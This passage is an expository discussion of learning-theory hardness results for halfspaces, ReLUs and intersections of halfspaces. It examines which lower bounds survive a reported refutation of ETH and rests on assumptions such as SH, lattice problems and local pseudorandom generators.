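**Noisy halfspaces.** The bound that Diakonikolas and colleagues proved survives because it doesn't need the full strength of ETH. A learner that beat it would save a fixed power in the exponent of the running time for the gap version of 3-SAT, which SH also rules out. The gap version is hard under SH because Dinur's theorem converts any formula into one with a gap that is longer by only a polylogarithmic factor. The full proof uses constraints with larger gaps, but the $o(1)$ in the original bound already allowed for a longer formula. Learners may use randomness, so the argument needs the randomised version of SH, and Brunner and colleagues show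 that the gap version is also hard under that assumption.

**Robust halfspaces.** A robust learner must classify an input correctly even after an adversary moves it slightly. If the adversary can move it by a Euclidean distance of up to $\gamma$, a halfspace's robust error equals its $\gamma$-margin error, so the same lower bound applies. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) used Gap-ETH to remove the $o(1)$ from the exponent. SH cannot replace Gap-ETH there, because it does not distinguish $n$ from $n/\sqrt{\log n}$.

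**Exact agnostic learning.** The bound for $\alpha = 1$ assumes that the clique problem is hard. ETH implies this assumption, but the assumption could still hold if ETH is false (Molter (2026), *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*).

ETH also implied the stronger statement that finding a clique of $k$ vertices among $n$ takes time $n^{\Omega(k)}$, even allowing an arbitrary extra factor that depends only on $k$. For halfspaces, where $k$ is of order $1/\gamma^2$, this means that the exponent of $d/\varepsilon$ must grow in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$. Molter describes a new hypothesis by Szeider that would restore the statement. Under this hypothesis, if a graph's vertices form a $k \times k$ grid, finding a clique with one vertex in each row takes time $2^{\Omega(k\log k)}$, about as long as trying every choice.

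**One ReLU.** The assumption about dense subgraphs behind this bound was refuted along with ETH. SH still rules out good polynomial-time approximations for the densest-subgraph problem, but the known proof uses a reduction that takes subexponential time. Recovering an exponent near $1/\varepsilon^2$ would require ruling out almost every subexponential algorithm. Minimising the squared error of a ReLU is still NP-hard, because that theorem is proved separately.

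Gottlieb and co-authors assumed ETH in their lower bound for proper learners of intersections of halfspaces. If their reduction from 3-SAT lengthens the formula by a fixed power, the conversion rule weakens the exponent by an arbitrarily small constant. Other results show, without assuming ETH, that proper learning is hard even when two halfspaces fit the data.

The refutation does not make any of these learning problems easier in practice, and no one has shown that it makes them easier in theory. In his Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because writing that problem as a 3-SAT formula takes too many variables.

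Halfspaces appear to have the same problem. At $\gamma = \varepsilon = 0.1$, there are about 10,000 examples with at least 100 coordinates each after random projection. A formula that checks a candidate halfspace against all of them would have to encode a million products. At a million variables, the new algorithm reduces the exponent by only about 3%, ignoring constants, which leaves it far above the exponent of a direct search, which is in the hundreds or thousands.

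### The assumptions that still stand

Most hardness results for improper learners of networks rely on lattice problems, and the October algorithms do not directly undermine the hardness of these problems. Checking a candidate secret for LWE in dimension $n$ takes on the order of $n^2$ multiplications, so the obvious 3-SAT formula has at least that many variables. Solving that formula would take far longer than running known lattice algorithms, which run in time $2^{O(n)}$.

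P ≠ NP would probably not be enough to prove the lattice assumptions. The difficulty of estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector depends on the error factor allowed, as Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, summarise:

| Error factor allowed | What is known |
|---|---|
| Constant | NP-hard |
| About $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ | In coAM, so NP-hard only if the polynomial hierarchy collapses |
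| $2^{O(n\log\log n/\log n)}$ | Solvable in polynomial time |

The cryptosystems behind the results on intersections rely on the problem being hard to approximate within a factor of about $n^{1.5}$. For $n = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000, while the second row begins at 10. The problem gets easier as the factor grows, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard at the factor these cryptosystems use.

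The October algorithms apply directly to local pseudorandom generators. Each output bit translates into at most $2^\ell$ clauses on the $\ell$ seed bits that determine it, where $\ell$ is constant. Finding the seed is then a satisfiability problem with $n$ variables and clauses of fixed length, which the algorithms solve in time $2^{o(n)}$. This does not contradict Daniely and Vardi's assumption or the random $K$-SAT assumption, because both rule out only polynomial-time algorithms.

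P versus NP is still open. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026) that settling it requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. A proof that P = NP would refute the lattice assumptions and break the generators.

### What a faster attack on LWE would change

An algorithm that solves LWE in dimension $n$ in time $2^{\sqrt n}$ would be a major result in cryptography, but intersections of halfspaces would remain hard to learn in polynomial time, because $2^{\sqrt n}$ grows faster than any polynomial.

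In Klivans and Sherstov's construction with $n = 10{,}000$, a ciphertext has about 270,000 bits, and adding the products of pairs of bits gives $d \approx 3.6 \times 10^{10}$ inputs. A learner that ran in $d^2$ steps would break the encryption in about $2^{70}$ steps, ignoring overheads, whereas the hypothetical attack takes $2^{100}$. The gap widens as $n$ grows. Only a polynomial-time attack on LWE would rule out this argument.

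A subexponential attack on lattice problems would weaken the more precise lower bounds. Tiegel assumes that lattice problems take time $2^{\Omega(n)}$ and concludes that learning $\sqrt d$ halfspaces takes $2^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$. If the true time were $2^{\sqrt n}$, the same reduction would give a lower bound of only about $2^{d^{1/4}}$. Patel and Vempala's algorithm would then no longer match the lattice lower bound, and a faster algorithm might exist. The lower bound $2^{B^c}$ for networks of norm $B$ would still hold, but with a smaller constant $c$.

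Even a polynomial-time attack would not in itself be a learning algorithm, because it would decrypt messages from one family of cryptosystems, while a learner must handle every intersection of halfspaces and every input distribution. The attack would remove the lattice evidence for hardness but leave the evidence from random $K$-SAT and local generators.

### Improper learning and NP-hardness

Ideally, hardness for improper learners would follow from P ≠ NP alone, which is weaker than any of the assumptions about lattices, generators or random formulas. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found a barrier to proving this by any reduction whose queries to the learner do not depend on its earlier answers.

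Blanc and colleagues avoided this barrier in 2025 by limiting the learner's data. In their class, the rule for a formula $\varphi$ labels the input $(\varphi, i)$ with the $i$-th bit of an encoded satisfying assignment, and labels every other input 0. A learner with about $n$ examples sees most of the encoded bits and can recover the rest, because the encoding is an error-correcting code.

A learner that succeeded with very few examples could be used to solve satisfiability:

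1. Draw, say, 20 inputs of the form $(\varphi, i)$ with random positions $i$. Their correct labels are unknown.
2. Run the learner on all $2^{20}$ possible ways of labelling them, about a million in total.
3. Decode each resulting predictor into an assignment and check whether it satisfies $\varphi$.

One of the labellings is correct, so if $\varphi$ is satisfiable, the learner will probably produce a satisfying assignment. If the number of examples is proportional to $\log n$, the number of labellings is polynomial in $n$, so no polynomial-time learner can succeed with that few examples unless RP = NP. This holds for improper learners too, because step 3 works for any accurate predictor. But the result does not apply to learners with polynomially many examples, unlike the hardness results for halfspaces and networks.

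The refutation of ETH removes the basis for one result of Blanc and colleagues, who showed under randomised ETH that learning from fewer than $\delta n$ examples, for some constant $\delta$, takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$. Under randomised SH, their theorem should still give a time of about $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for learners with $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ examples. They also considered a stronger assumption, that some problems whose solutions take time $p(n)$ to check require time $2^{\Omega(p(n))}$ to solve on a randomised Turing machine. That assumption is false too. Fortnow's October post reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new algorithm solves every such problem in time $2^{o(p(n))}$.

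Hirahara and Nanashima study how the length of the hypothesis affects hardness. Their problem is to distinguish data that some program of length $s$ predicts almost perfectly from data that no program of length up to $\sigma s$ predicts much better than chance. They prove that this is NP-hard for $\sigma = \ell^{1-o(1)}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of advice needed to generate the examples.

An improper learner may output a program polynomially longer than the target, which corresponds to a much larger $\sigma$. For $\sigma$ between a constant times $\ell$ and any polynomial in the input size, Hirahara and Nanashima show that the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography requires them. Closing the narrow gap between $\ell^{1-o(1)}$ and a constant times $\ell$ would settle the long-standing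 open question of whether one-way functions exist if NP is hard on average. The optimisation problem behind their NP-hardness proof lies in coAM once $\sigma$ reaches a constant times $\ell$, so extending that proof across the gap would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.
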